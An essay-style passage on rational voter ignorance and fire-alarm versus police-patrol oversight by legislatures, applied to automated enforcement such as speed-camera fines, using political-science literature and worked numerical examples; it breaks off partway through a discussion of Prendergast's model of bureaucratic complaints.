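# Rational Ignorance and Fire-Alarm Oversight of Automated Enforcement

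## Why do citizens ignore most of what officials do?

Public officials make many more decisions than anyone outside government could follow. Every year, in any large democracy, they assess taxes, refuse benefits and fine motorists by the million, and most citizens hear of a decision only when it concerns them. A legislature might still keep officials under control by waiting for people with a grievance to report it and then acting on the reports, an approach Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named fire-alarm oversight in 1984. At that time, people made nearly every decision. Software now makes or triggers many of them, in numbers no office of clerks could match, and it is an open question whether complaints are still enough to keep officials under control.

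The theory builds on an older one, which holds that most citizens have no good reason to pay attention to what officials do. In economics, a principal is someone who has another person, the agent, act for her. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) defines accountability as the principal's ability to make the agent answer for what he does, through rewards and sanctions. Voters are the principals of elected politicians, and a legislature is the principal of the agencies that carry out its laws. An overseer is any body with the power to correct such an agency: a legislature, a court, or an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies. An alarm is any complaint, appeal, lawsuit or public report that tells an overseer that a decision may be wrong.

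An enforcement decision imposes a burden, such as a fine, a demand for repayment or a suspended licence, on someone who has, or is thought to have, broken a rule or incurred a debt. The decision is automated when software imposes the burden, or triggers it with little human review, as when a speed camera's reading leads to a fine by post.

### Downs's argument

The economist Anthony Downs published the classic account of why voters know so little. The journalist Walter Lippmann had already described the ignorant citizen, and Jensen, in *Anthony Downs and the Equilibrium Theory of Democracy*, traces how Downs turned that description into a claim about economic rationality. The claim, known as rational ignorance, is that people stay uninformed because getting the information would take more time, money or effort than they expect it to be worth to them.

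*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) assumes that a citizen treats an election purely as a way to get the government that will benefit her most. She compares what the party in power has done for her with what she thinks its rivals would have done. To do this, she has to find out what the government did and how it affected her, which takes time even when the information is free. So she should get another piece of information only if she expects to gain more from it than she gives up to get it.

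The return on this information is tiny. It helps her as a voter only if it switches her vote from the worse party to the better one, and that switch matters only if her vote decides the election, since otherwise the same party wins whatever she does. The information is therefore worth at most the gain from having the better party in office multiplied by the chance that her vote is decisive.

If the better candidate is worth $1,000 to a voter and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, then information that identifies that candidate is worth $0.0001 to her. This assumes she would otherwise have voted the wrong way; if she had an even chance of guessing right, the information would be worth half as much. If she values her time at $15 an hour, a minute of reading costs her 25 cents, or 2,500 times the higher figure. Reading for that minute would be worthwhile only if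 the better candidate were worth at least $2.5 million to her.

Downs accepts that everyone picks up some "free" information in daily life, from talk with colleagues, a newspaper in the barber's shop, or the radio on the drive to work. He thinks any effort beyond that is irrational for most people. He lists four kinds of people who may rationally make the effort: those who enjoy being informed, those who expect a very close election, those who want to influence how their neighbours vote, and those who want to lobby for a policy. The last two groups matter most for what officials do. They present only the facts that favour their side, and a government that wants votes has to give them more than their proportional weight because they may sway people who have not looked into the question.

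An obvious objection to the sum above is that it counts only the voter's own gain. If she cared equally about 20 million fellow citizens, and the better candidate were worth $1,000 to each, her one-in-10-million chance would be worth $2,000, which would easily justify an evening's reading. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, reports that several philosophers and social scientists have defended voting on expected-value grounds, especially in American swing states, and that one could extend the defence to the reading a good vote requires. He also reports Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman's reply that the case holds only for a small and unusually knowledgeable group. Their reply has some force, because the altruistic voter has to work out which candidate is better for 20 million strangers, which is much harder than working out which is better for her.

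Another worry is that if a negligible chance of deciding the election makes reading about politics pointless, it makes voting pointless too, yet people vote. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, repeats Thomas Schwartz's remark that someone walking to a polling station has a better chance of being robbed than of deciding the election, and he finds Downs's attempts to resolve this problem only partly persuasive. The theory seems to be a good explanation of why people make little effort, but it doesn't explain well why they make any effort at all.

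### Informed voters as a public good

Downs argues that voters' ignorance harms nearly everyone, not only the ignorant. When most voters know which policies serve them and more or less agree, a government has to follow those policies or lose office. Every member of the majority then benefits, including those who never followed the news. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can exclude the people who did not help to provide it.

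Suppose that 20 million voters could ensure that the better candidate wins if each spent $10 worth of time reading. Together they would spend $200 million and gain $20 billion. But a voter who skips the reading saves $10 and, on the earlier figures, gives up a hundredth of a cent. Every voter has the same reason to skip it, so nobody reads. Downs calls being informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational".

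Governments usually solve problems of this kind by compulsion. They tax everyone for national defence, and each taxpayer accepts it because the others pay too. Downs doubts that governments could compel citizens to be informed, because nobody can easily measure how well informed a person is, there is no agreed amount that she ought to know, and the intrusion into private life would probably do more harm than good. Democracies have gone no further than requiring schoolchildren to take civics. Cameron and Gordon point to another solution. If citizens could learn what politicians do with almost no expense or effort, free-riding on other people's efforts would hardly matter. An alarm is attractive for this reason, since somebody else bears the burden of sounding it.

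### One penalty among ten million

An election is about the easiest political event for the public to follow, because it has a set date, offers few choices and gets newspaper coverage. A single official act has none of these advantages.

Suppose an agency issues 10 million automated penalties a year, each for $60, and 2% of them are wrong. If each wrong penalty goes to a different person and all of those people pay, 200,000 people wrongly pay a total of $12 million a year, out of the $600 million the agency demands. These figures are invented. The 2% is the error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone contests them. It is different from the contest rate, which is the share of all decisions that people challenge, and the overturn rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that are reversed.

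If a citizen who has received no penalty and 20 million other voters each felt the $12 million as though they had lost an equal share of it, which is a very generous assumption, each share would be 60 cents. Even if the next election were decided on this issue alone, her one-in-10-million chance of deciding it would make the issue worth six millionths of a cent to her. In practice, the election will be decided on many issues, and she has only one vote to cover them all.

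She might instead inspect the agency's work directly. If checking one random penalty takes her an hour, she should expect to spend about fifty hours for each error she finds. At $15 an hour, that is $750 of her time to uncover $60 that belongs to someone else. She could also learn very little from that one error about whether the error rate is 2% or 10%.

A person who has been wrongly penalised is in a different position. The $60 is her own money, and she can recover it without depending on the result of a vote. She needs little effort to get the information because it arrives in the post, and she may already know that the car in the photograph is not hers. She may still not complain, however, and like each of the other 199,999, she knows only about her own case.

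### Can a barely informed electorate still choose well?

Downs infers from individual voters' ignorance that an election will fail to reflect what the majority would want. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, separates these claims. The weak version of rational ignorance is that each voter puts little or no effort into getting information, and the strong version is that the election is no more likely than a coin toss to serve the majority. In his model, the weak version is true but the strong version can be false.

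In the model, an odd number of voters choose between two options. Some are partisans who always vote the same way. The rest are moderates, who gain an amount *r* if the option that suits the circumstances wins but do not know which one that is. A moderate can acquire a signal that points to the right option with probability 1/2 + *x*. She chooses the signal's quality, *x*, at a cost *C*(*x*) that rises faster and faster as quality improves. At *x* = 0 the signal costs nothing and is no better than a coin toss. She does best where the marginal cost of quality equals its marginal benefit, which is *r* multiplied by the chance that all the other voters split evenly.

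As the electorate grows, that chance shrinks, and so does the quality that each moderate buys. What happens to the election depends on the price of the very first scrap of information:

- If the first scrap has a real marginal cost, *C*′(0) > 0, then beyond a certain size of electorate nobody buys any information and the result is a coin toss. Here Downs is right in full.
- If the first scrap costs practically nothing, *C*′(0) = 0, every moderate buys a little, however large the electorate. The outcome then depends on how fast the marginal cost climbs from zero, which the second derivative *C*″(0) measures.
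- If *C*″(0) is also zero, the probability of the right choice approaches certainty.
- If *C*″(0) is some positive number *c*, the probability approaches Φ(*k*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution, φ is its density and *k* solves *k*/φ(*k*) = 4(*r*/*c*)(1 − 2ε). Each voter has a chance ε of being a partisan of one side and the same chance of being a partisan of the other.
- If *C*″(0) is infinite, the probability falls back to one half.

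With a cost of *x*², *r* = 1 and hardly any partisans, the formula gives a limit of about 0.74.

Voters who each know almost nothing can still make a good choice as a group. If a million voters each have a 50.05% chance of voting for the right option, on average 500,500 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 500. The right option loses only when its vote falls about one standard deviation or more below that average, so it wins about 84% of the time. In Martinelli's intermediate case, the quality of each voter's information falls as the electorate grows, but only as fast as the random variation in the vote share, so the voters' small lean toward the right option still affects the outcome.

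This defense of elections depends on three conditions. First, voters' mistakes must be independent of one another, since errors caused by a misleading broadcast that everybody hears will not average out. Second, the first bit of information must take almost no effort to acquire, which Martinelli thinks is a mild requirement if it amounts to paying a little attention to what one hears anyway. The third condition, that elections be very close, is harder to meet. Elections in his model almost always are, which keeps voters interested. If each of 10 million other voters were equally likely to go either way, the chance of an exact tie would be about 1 in 4,000, and information about a $1,000 difference would be worth some 25 cents, enough to justify a minute's reading. But many real contests are lopsided. Zaller cites a sample of 22 members of the US House of Representatives seeking re-election,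 collected by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, in which 17 won with at least 55% of the vote.

In any case, Martinelli's result does not carry over to the agency's penalties. His voters do well because counting their votes combines the little that each of them knows about a single question. Citizens do not vote on whether a particular driver owed $60, and they will not read about it in the newspaper at the barber's shop.

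More information does not always help voters, either. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, model a politician whose views are more extreme than the voter's. If the voter can observe only how well off she is, the politician chooses a policy somewhere between his wishes and hers. If she can observe the policy itself, a compromise reveals that he is not a moderate, so he must either imitate one completely or give up on re-election and choose the policy he prefers. When he has little to gain from staying in office, he chooses his preferred policy, and the voter gets worse policy now but learns whom to remove. When he has a lot to gain, he imitates a moderate, and she gets better policy but cannot tell him from a real one. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much the future matters to her. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that facts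 about voters cannot settle whether competence helps them unless we also consider how politicians behave. They do not claim that ignorant voters would be better governed.

### Citizens who watch without reading

Arnold drew a more hopeful conclusion by looking at the politicians' side. In a 1993 argument that Cameron and Gordon quote at length, he says that citizens can control legislators without following what they do, because the possibility of public attention is usually enough. Challengers search an incumbent's voting record for anything they can use against him, and groups hurt by a policy publicise who was responsible. The incumbent cannot know in advance which of his votes will come up in the next campaign, so he tries to anticipate what citizens would think if someone told them, and avoids the votes that look most dangerous.

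Cameron and Gordon call the people who give such warnings sentinels, and they accept the argument only with conditions. Activists have their own interests, which bias what they report. Challengers can be very informative, but only when voters can verify the charge with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls it fake, and many voters will disregard it. An incumbent's vote on a bill is on the public record, but a 2% error rate in penalties isn't recorded anywhere unless somebody has measured it. An official therefore has little reason to fear that an unmeasured error rate will be published.

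Michael Schudson, a historian of journalism and citizenship, attacks the expectation that citizens should be informed. In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, Schudson (1998) describes California's 1996 voter information guide as this ideal taken to an absurd extreme, and he points out that the ideal is fairly recent. Voters in colonial Virginia announced their choice aloud in front of the sheriff and drank rum punch with the candidate they had favoured. In the mid-nineteenth century, party workers handed voters printed ballots and sometimes a dollar or two. Only the reforms of about 1880 to 1910 made independent study of the issues a civic duty. Turnout fell from between 75% and 80% to under 50% in the 1920s, and Schudson attributes the decline partly to those reforms.

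Schudson proposes replacing the informed citizen with the "monitorial" citizen, who scans the headlines and stays ready to act. He compares such citizens to parents beside a swimming pool, who look idle and aren't gathering information but will move at once if a child is in trouble. People rely on dairies and inspectors to make milk safe, and he asks why politics alone should require everyone to be a backpacker who does everything for herself. This is a persuasive defence of ordinary citizens, but it depends on the parents being able to see the pool. They can see when a child is in trouble, but a wrong penalty notice looks like a correct one to everyone except the person who receives it.

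Zaller, a political scientist, used Schudson's idea of the citizen to set a standard for journalists. He argues that news should work like a burglar alarm, drawing attention to urgent problems in loud and entertaining bursts, but not so often that people stop listening. He adapts the metaphor from McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarm, but prefers a burglar alarm because it suggests catching a culprit in the act and often rouses ordinary people, whereas a fire alarm summons officials. He finds some support in Arnold's study of local newspapers. The papers averaged 81 articles on each of the five close House races and about 18 on each of the other 17. Zaller also had an assistant look up every case since 1990 in which the House Ethics Committee had ruled on a complaint, and the member's local newspaper had covered all nine. He concedes that the system sometimes fails, and one of the close races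 received only 16 articles.

Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replies that the news already works this way, and that the constant alarms drive people away. In the 1990s, murder rates in the United States fell while television news covered more and more murders. Politicians responded to the apparent crime wave, and long prison sentences followed. Zaller's standard does not account for such false alarms or for problems that set off no alarm. Bennett says that reporters tend to wait until officials quarrel in public, and that some subjects are too complicated or expensive to investigate without such a quarrel.

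The silent problem is the more serious of Bennett's objections for automated penalties. Zaller's best evidence concerns members of Congress, each of whom has a rival with every reason to attack him, whereas an agency that sends out fines has no rival trying to replace it. Its errors are small, scattered and technical, and officials may never quarrel about them. A press that follows conflict would probably miss them for a long time, though a striking enough case could still make the news.

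### Is the ignorance a choice?

Some critics deny the assumption behind this account, that people stay ignorant because they weigh the effort of learning against its benefits. Jeffrey Friedman, whose objections Gibbons sets out, argues that a low chance of deciding an election cannot explain the ignorance of people who have never thought about that chance. Most Americans who decline to register to vote do not give the futility of a single vote as their reason. Tom Hoffman, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, holds that most people are occupied with family and work and rarely consider whether to study politics. The critics use the term "radical ignorance" for people being so unaware of what they don't know that they never decide against learning it.

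Downs could reply that we should judge a model by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. Gibbons instead argues that rational choice, in Downs's sense, requires only that a person rank her options and consistently take the one she ranks highest, which she can do without calculating anything. Someone who overhears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan, and decides she would rather listen to music than look into it, is rationally ignorant of the plan even if she has never heard of a deciding vote. The same person is radically ignorant of the philosophical literature on property rights if it has never occurred to her that such a literature exists. Gibbons argues that the two kinds of ignorance can even coincide, since people respond to incentives without being aware of it.

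Critics such as Paul Gunn say that incentives cannot cure radical ignorance, because a person who does not know what she would gain by knowing will not go looking for it. Gibbons thinks that the right incentives could sometimes prompt her to look, and that they could also fail to prompt someone whose ignorance is rational. He suggests that the complexity of the information matters more. That seems right for the penalties. Almost anyone who opens a $60 notice can tell whether she was driving that day. But she would need records she has never seen to find out whether the software misreads one number plate in fifty, and she may not suspect that there is anything to find out.

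## How does fire-alarm oversight work, and why did legislators prefer it?

From the 1960s, many American political scientists said that Congress, like voters, seemed to ignore what officials did. It had given federal agencies broad powers to write and enforce rules and rarely appeared to check how they used them. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* quotes the political scientist John Bibby, who in 1968 called oversight "the neglected function", and reports a general consensus that lawmakers have been desultory about it. In the 1980s, the political scientist Morris Fiorina offered the explanation that oversight takes time and effort for which members of Congress get little electoral reward, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) recounts.

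The charge mattered because it bore on whether unelected officials were in effect making the law. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, reviews a long dispute between scholars who wanted to leave policy details to expert civil servants and scholars who feared this would put those details beyond democratic control. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.) Much of the dispute depends on the factual question of whether elected politicians can make an agency do what they want. If they can, they can use its expertise without giving up control of policy.

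McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress preferred a form of oversight that its critics had overlooked, and so had not neglected oversight. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, lists three explanations they were arguing against, all of which assume that the neglect was real. The first is that public policy is too complex for Congress to supervise the agencies it relies on. The second is that Congress wanted to keep agencies out of politics for the public's good, and the third is that Congress was too decentralised to set up strong enough oversight bodies.

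### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz distinguish two ways of overseeing an agency, which Magazinnik summarises in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, sending people to observe the agency's work in the field and holding hearings. No legislature could examine everything this way, so it examines a sample.

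In fire-alarm oversight, legislators rely on citizens and interest groups to monitor an agency. They give people access to information about what the agency is doing, allow them to challenge its decisions in court, and make it easier for them to act together. Legislators can then wait for complaints. Many of these will go to the agency or a judge and never reach a legislator.

The argument also assumes that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and therefore want credit for good things and as little blame as possible for bad ones. Finally, it assumes that agencies act as agents of Congress, so a legislator who hears of a violation can do something about it. From these assumptions, McCubbins and Schwartz infer that legislators will prefer alarms to patrols.

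The invented agency from the previous section, which issues 10 million penalties a year and gets 2% of them wrong, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a member of the House of Representatives has her staff check 1,000 penalties at random, spending an hour on each. They should find about 20 wrong ones. The 20 victims could live in any of the 435 House districts, so the 1,000 hours give her roughly a one-in-22 chance of finding a constituent to help. Nobody will thank her for the other 980 hours, which her staff spend confirming that the agency was right.

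A legislator who waits for complaints does not have to search for wrong penalties herself. About 460 people in an average district receive a wrong penalty each year. If only one in a hundred of them writes to her, she gets four or five letters, all from constituents who would welcome her help.

Alarms can also catch violations that a sample would miss. Suppose a badly installed camera leads the agency to wrongly penalise 50 people in one small town. A random check of 1,000 penalties out of 10 million has about a 0.5% chance of including any of those cases. If each of the 50 has a 10% chance of complaining, independently of the others, the chance that at least one complains is about 99.5%. This advantage depends on those people noticing the mistake, which is easy if the camera photographed somebody else's car and much harder if it overstated their speed by a few miles an hour.

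Fire-alarm oversight also shifts most of the work of finding and proving violations from legislators to others. Complainants use their own time, interest groups hire lawyers, and courts and agencies handle the cases. The total effort may well be greater than under police-patrol oversight, but legislators do little of it.

McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that Congress will not neglect oversight, because oversight by alarm rewards its members and takes them almost no effort. A lack of hearings is therefore weak evidence that agencies are out of control. Cameron and Gordon add that the prospect of an alarm may deter officials, much as Arnold thought it deters legislators. If so, few alarms could mean either that an agency is well supervised or that its victims have given up on complaining. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) later asked when legislators can learn from what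 others tell them.

### Do alarms serve the public as well?

McCubbins and Schwartz also claimed that alarms may serve the public better than patrols do, mainly because the goals in laws tend to be vague. Suppose a law requires an agency to charge "reasonable" late fees, and an auditor finds a $40 fee on an unpaid $5 toll. She can't tell from the law whether that is a violation. When the driver complains, legislators have to decide whether they meant to allow such a fee, and they can then write the answer into the law. A complaint also identifies who suffered and which agency was responsible, which a general review of the agency's work may never do. In Magazinnik's summary, they conclude that the bureaucracy is accountable to Congress "in the most democratic possible way".

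Under McCubbins and Schwartz's assumptions, legislators respond to an alarm because they want credit, and they earn credit for addressing a violation only if someone whose support they want has noticed it. People who cannot vote, or who do not know that an agency has wronged them, have much less to offer legislators. Brookings observes that fire-alarm oversight grabs headlines, which helps explain why it appeals to politicians but also suggests that they will find a dramatic abuse more rewarding to address than a common one.

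A group of scholars whom McNollgast labels New Progressives, among them the lawyer Jerry Mashaw, raise a different doubt. They prefer oversight that is rare and politically visible. They think one reason agencies fail is that elected officials constantly intervene in an agency's daily business, mostly out of sight and typically on behalf of an unhappy supporter. For example, a letter from a congresswoman's office may persuade the agency to cancel one driver's fine while the faulty camera keeps running. The driver is satisfied and the congresswoman gets the credit, so neither has much reason to pursue the matter further.

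### Who gets to sound the alarm?

A legislature that relies on complaints has to decide who can make them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast took up this problem in two articles, published in 1987 and 1989, arguing that the procedures an agency must follow, which look like neutral rules of fairness, are a means of political control.

Rules on notice determine who hears of a decision while it can still be changed, and rules on comment determine whose objections the agency has to read. Access to records often determines whether an objector has any evidence, and standing, the legal right to bring a case, determines whether a court will hear her case. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak. Weak evidence keeps a drug off the market if the manufacturer must prove it safe before selling it, but leaves a chemical on sale if an agency must prove it dangerous before banning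 it.

Federal rulemaking is a good example, and *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow, 1994) examines it in detail. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must first publish notice of a proposed rule, and anyone interested may send written comments. The agency must then publish the final rule, with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, and ordinarily wait thirty days before the rule takes effect. Courts also require the agency to release critical data, such as test results, early enough for people to criticise them, and to respond to important comments. If the final rule differs too much from the proposed one, the agency has to propose it again.

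All this gives a group that dislikes the rule the time and material to alert a friendly legislator. According to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, it also "stacks the deck" in favour of the interests that Congress meant the law to help. Those interests give the agency information that favours them, and if the agency ignores it, they call on Congress. The agency knows that it could then face a hostile hearing, a budget cut or a defeat in court, so from the start it keeps closer to what Congress wanted.

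Asimow, a law professor, accepts that this explains some of the special procedures that Congress has attached to particular laws, but he doubts that it explains the basic one. He knows of no sign of this purpose in the Act's legislative history. The procedure also gives the same opportunity to groups that opposed the original law as to groups that supported it, and if it helps anyone, it tends to help whoever is best organised when the agency proposes the rule. By then the coalition that passed the law may have lost its majority, in which case different politicians will answer the alarm. He also warns against adding more procedure to improve the alarms, because of the cost and delay.

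A test of the theory supports his doubts. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines notice and comment during a reform of the fees paid to physicians by Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. If the procedure had biased decisions as Congress wished, the agency should have responded most to the people the new system was supposed to benefit. It was more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall. The study covers a single reform and does not rule out that Congress influenced the agency in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that people about to lose money work harder at their comments than people about to gain it.

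Magazinnik contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz with Rachel Potter, a political scientist who argues that agencies turn the procedures imposed on them to their own advantage. Agencies move first, and they can write rules that commit them in advance to what they already wanted to do. Her example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The Act's more than 2,400 pages did not settle whether contraception would be free to insured women. The Department of Health and Human Services made it free with a rule, though most people credit the Act. It is hard to complain that an agency has departed from Congress's wishes when Congress has said nothing on the subject.

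### How much do legislators inspect?

Several studies have found that legislators do more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz's theory predicts. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite earlier works, going back to Joel Aberbach's in 1990, as evidence that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, despite their reputation. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, argue that scholars had largely failed to ask what oversight is. They define it broadly, as reviewing, monitoring and supervising how the executive branch carries out policy. Using new quantitative and qualitative data, they find that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had thought.

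Selin and Moore also suggest why legislators would conduct oversight that the public never sees. Gathering information takes effort, so a legislator who does it shows the agency that she cares enough about a policy to work to change it. The agency can then adjust. This partly answers Fiorina, since it gives legislators a reason to inspect even if voters don't notice.

MacDonald (2023), however, found that oversight by one important committee, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, fell substantially from the late 1980s. He used transcripts of the committee's hearings from 1969 to 2018. The committee continued to hold hearings that were not about bills, but it used more and more of them to examine policies and fewer to examine what officials were doing, so a simple count of hearings could have missed the change. MacDonald leaves open whether other committees changed in the same way.

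Aberbach himself, though generally positive about oversight, has warned against judging it by the number of meetings. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*, he said that one congressional eye was wide open, seeing what committee majorities wanted it to see, while the other was almost shut. The second eye stood for the reviews of programmes that committees carry out to renew or amend the laws behind them. These reviews are slow and regular, close to what McCubbins and Schwartz meant by a patrol.

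Other researchers have asked when committees investigate. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* studies how often committees open alarm-style investigations and how long these last, and links both to partisan conflict between Congress and the president. McGrath (2012) treats hearings as a strategic tool for keeping control of policy, and tests whether legislators' use of them depends on institutional conditions. He says this approach explains changes in oversight over time better than studies focused on individual members do. If partisan conflict drives investigations, legislators will respond faster to an alarm that embarrasses the other party's president than to an equally justified one that embarrasses a president of their own party.

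These findings are hard to use as a test of the theory. McCubbins and Schwartz count hearings as a tool of patrol, but a committee may well hold a hearing because a group has complained. MacDonald and McGrath say that committees often respond to alarms by using oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. A large number of hearings could therefore mean that legislators patrol a lot or that they answer many alarms, and a researcher would have to find out what prompted each hearing to tell which. Congress also patrols through its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes and audits their spending. So the claim that Congress does very little patrolling looks wrong, though the claim that its members would rather respond to complaints than look for problems themselves has held up better.

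A hearing can make a difference however it starts. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that Congress is poorly designed to provide oversight, but that its hearings still significantly affect how agencies behave.

### Leaving it to a colleague

Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody acts on the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars had explained much about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies, but far less about why an individual legislator decides to intervene in an agency's decision. Good procedures reduce the need for such interventions, but Hall and Miler argue that the procedures sometimes cannot work without them.

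Fire-alarm oversight may fail because legislators can free-ride on one another, just as voters do. Somebody has to read the complaint, question the agency and negotiate a remedy, but every legislator who wanted the problem fixed benefits. Suppose a correction takes 40 hours of staff time, and each of 100 legislators would give up 2 hours to get it. Together they would give up 200 hours, five times what is needed, but none of them would give up 40 alone.

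The problem remains even if the correction is worth the trouble to each legislator on her own. If it is worth *b* to each of *N* legislators and takes effort *c*, which is less than *b*, from whoever does the work, each would still prefer a colleague to do it. If they cannot agree on who should act and all behave alike, then in equilibrium each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The probability that nobody answers a justified alarm is then (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *N*/(*N* − 1), which rises with the number of legislators. When *c* is half of *b*, it is 25% for two legislators, 46% for ten and almost 50% for a whole chamber.

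McCubbins and Schwartz treat Congress more or less as a single principal. This weakens their claim that it will not neglect its responsibility, because individual legislators must do the work of oversight. Alarms reduce that work, *c*, because the complainant has already done part of it, but the legislator who responds must still do the rest. Patrols have the same problem, with a larger *c*.

Congress has some protection against legislators waiting for one another to act. A legislator who answers an alarm can keep the credit for herself, which may be worth more to her than her share of the benefit from fixing the problem. Committees also concentrate responsibility among a few members. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* reports that two-thirds of the senior staff Aberbach interviewed said committee chairs had the major influence over oversight decisions. A chair cannot so easily wait for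 a colleague to act, though alarms about a subject may go unanswered if the chair has no interest in it.

### Trade associations and motorists

Legislators can earn credit most easily from organised groups. McCubbins and Schwartz's theory allows for alarms from individual citizens, but it works best when the alarms come from groups that monitor policy professionally. For $10 a member, a trade association with 5,000 members can spend $50,000 a year on a lawyer who reads every proposed rule. The lawyer needs to read only one public document to know how a rule will affect them all. She also knows which legislators sit on the relevant committee, and those legislators are aware that her members vote and donate. The physicians who expected Medicare to cut their fees were in a similar position, since they could all object to the same published proposal.

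An automated penalty reaches one person at a time. The 200,000 people whom the invented agency wrongly penalises lose $12 million between them, enough to pay for many lawyers, but each receives a separate letter about a separate event, so they have no list of one another and no reason to think they are a group. Notice and comment may have let the public object to the rule that set the penalty, but the rule would not have included how often the software misreads a number plate. Each person can appeal, but a successful appeal refunds only that person's $60, and the other 199,999 do not hear about it. A congresswoman who receives four or five letters cannot easily tell whether they describe the only mistakes in her district or a few of 460.

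## When should an overseer believe an alarm, and what does silence show?

A congresswoman gets a letter from a driver angry about a $60 speed-camera fine. She was not on the road and has not seen the camera's records. The camera may have been faulty, or the driver may have been speeding and want his money back, and he would write much the same letter either way. If she believes every letter, her staff will spend time helping people who broke the law, but if she believes none, nobody has any reason to write. She also has to decide what to infer from the drivers who did not write.

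### Four reasons to believe an informant

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, argue that a legislator who lacks expertise can learn enough from others to protect herself, even if they would like to deceive her, as long as she knows something about their incentives. In their account, an agent such as a committee or a ministry proposes a policy, and the legislator either accepts it or keeps the existing one. An informant who knows what the proposal would do can advise her. They describe four conditions, any one of which may be enough for her to learn from him.

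One reason to believe an alarm is that raising it took costly action. If it takes $100 to make a proposal, whoever makes it must expect to gain at least $100. A driver who values his time at $15 an hour and spends an hour on an appeal must expect it to be worth at least $15. This doesn't show that he is innocent, because a guilty driver wants the $60 at stake just as much. But suppose that whoever hears the appeals is usually right, so that innocent drivers win 80% of the time and guilty ones 10%. An appeal is worth $48 to an innocent driver and $6 to a guilty one, so only the innocent driver will spend an hour on it. If an appeal took five minutes, both would make one.

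Another condition is a penalty for lying, such as the loss of a lobbyist's reputation. In Lupia and McCubbins's example, the agent has proposed either X or Y, and the informant knows which but the legislator does not. The informant receives $19 if the legislator accepts X, $24 if she accepts Y and $11 if she rejects the proposal. He therefore wants her to accept either one, since he gains $8 from X or $13 from Y compared with a rejection. If he lies, he pays $10.

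Suppose that X would leave the legislator worse off than the existing policy. The informant would call X an improvement if there were no penalty for lying, but the $10 penalty stops him because he would gain only $8 from X. So if he says that the proposal is an improvement, she can infer that it is Y. If Y would help her, the penalty has made his advice completely reliable. But if X would help her and Y would harm her, the penalty has no effect. He recommends X truthfully and lies about Y, because the $13 he would gain from Y exceeds the penalty.

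A penalty therefore deters a liar only if it exceeds what he stands to gain and he expects someone to catch him. In the formal model, he pays only if a third person reveals the truth. If that happens a quarter of the time, the $10 penalty costs him $2.50 on average, and he will lie about X after all. The problem is worse for small complaints. Suppose an agency checks one driver's complaint in ten and refunds the rest without checking. A guilty driver can expect to gain $54 by lying, so the agency would need a fine of at least $540 to deter him. A fine that large would also frighten off honest drivers who worry that nobody will believe them.

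Shared preferences are a third reason for belief. A legislator can treat an informant's claim as true if she is certain that he wants the same outcome as she does, and should treat it as uninformative if she is certain that he wants a different one. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that regulators' critics often share Congress's preferences. People who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, and they usually hold more extreme views than Congress or the agency, both of which have to satisfy several groups. Congress tends to know what each group wants, and Bawn thinks it is more likely to be unsure what its current policy is doing.

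The remaining condition is that someone else may verify the claim. An informant who expects this has less to gain from lying. Lupia and McCubbins say that rivals make good verifiers, and that some constitutions create more rivals than others. An American legislator can listen to two chambers, a separately elected president and competing committees. A British backbencher has fewer independent sources, and because she needs her party's endorsement at the next election, she may be unable to act on what she learns. For the $60 penalty, the driver's rival is the agency, which has the camera's records and wants the penalty to stand. The overseer benefits from this rivalry only if she can see the records too.

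### Nobody complains about a favour

Even when every complaint is true, complaints reveal only some of an agency's mistakes, because people report wrongful refusals but not wrongful favours. For example, a guilty suspect has no reason to point out that the police should have arrested him, as Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) observes. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, works out how this affects officials who know that a complaint may lead to an investigation.

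In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to grant someone a benefit. The right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the official's judgement is correct with probability *q*, which is higher if she works carefully. The applicant knows the right answer but wants the benefit regardless. Superiors can investigate a case, at a cost, and they penalise the official if they find she was wrong. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always finds the truth and that complaining takes a little effort, so an applicant complains only when he has a good case.

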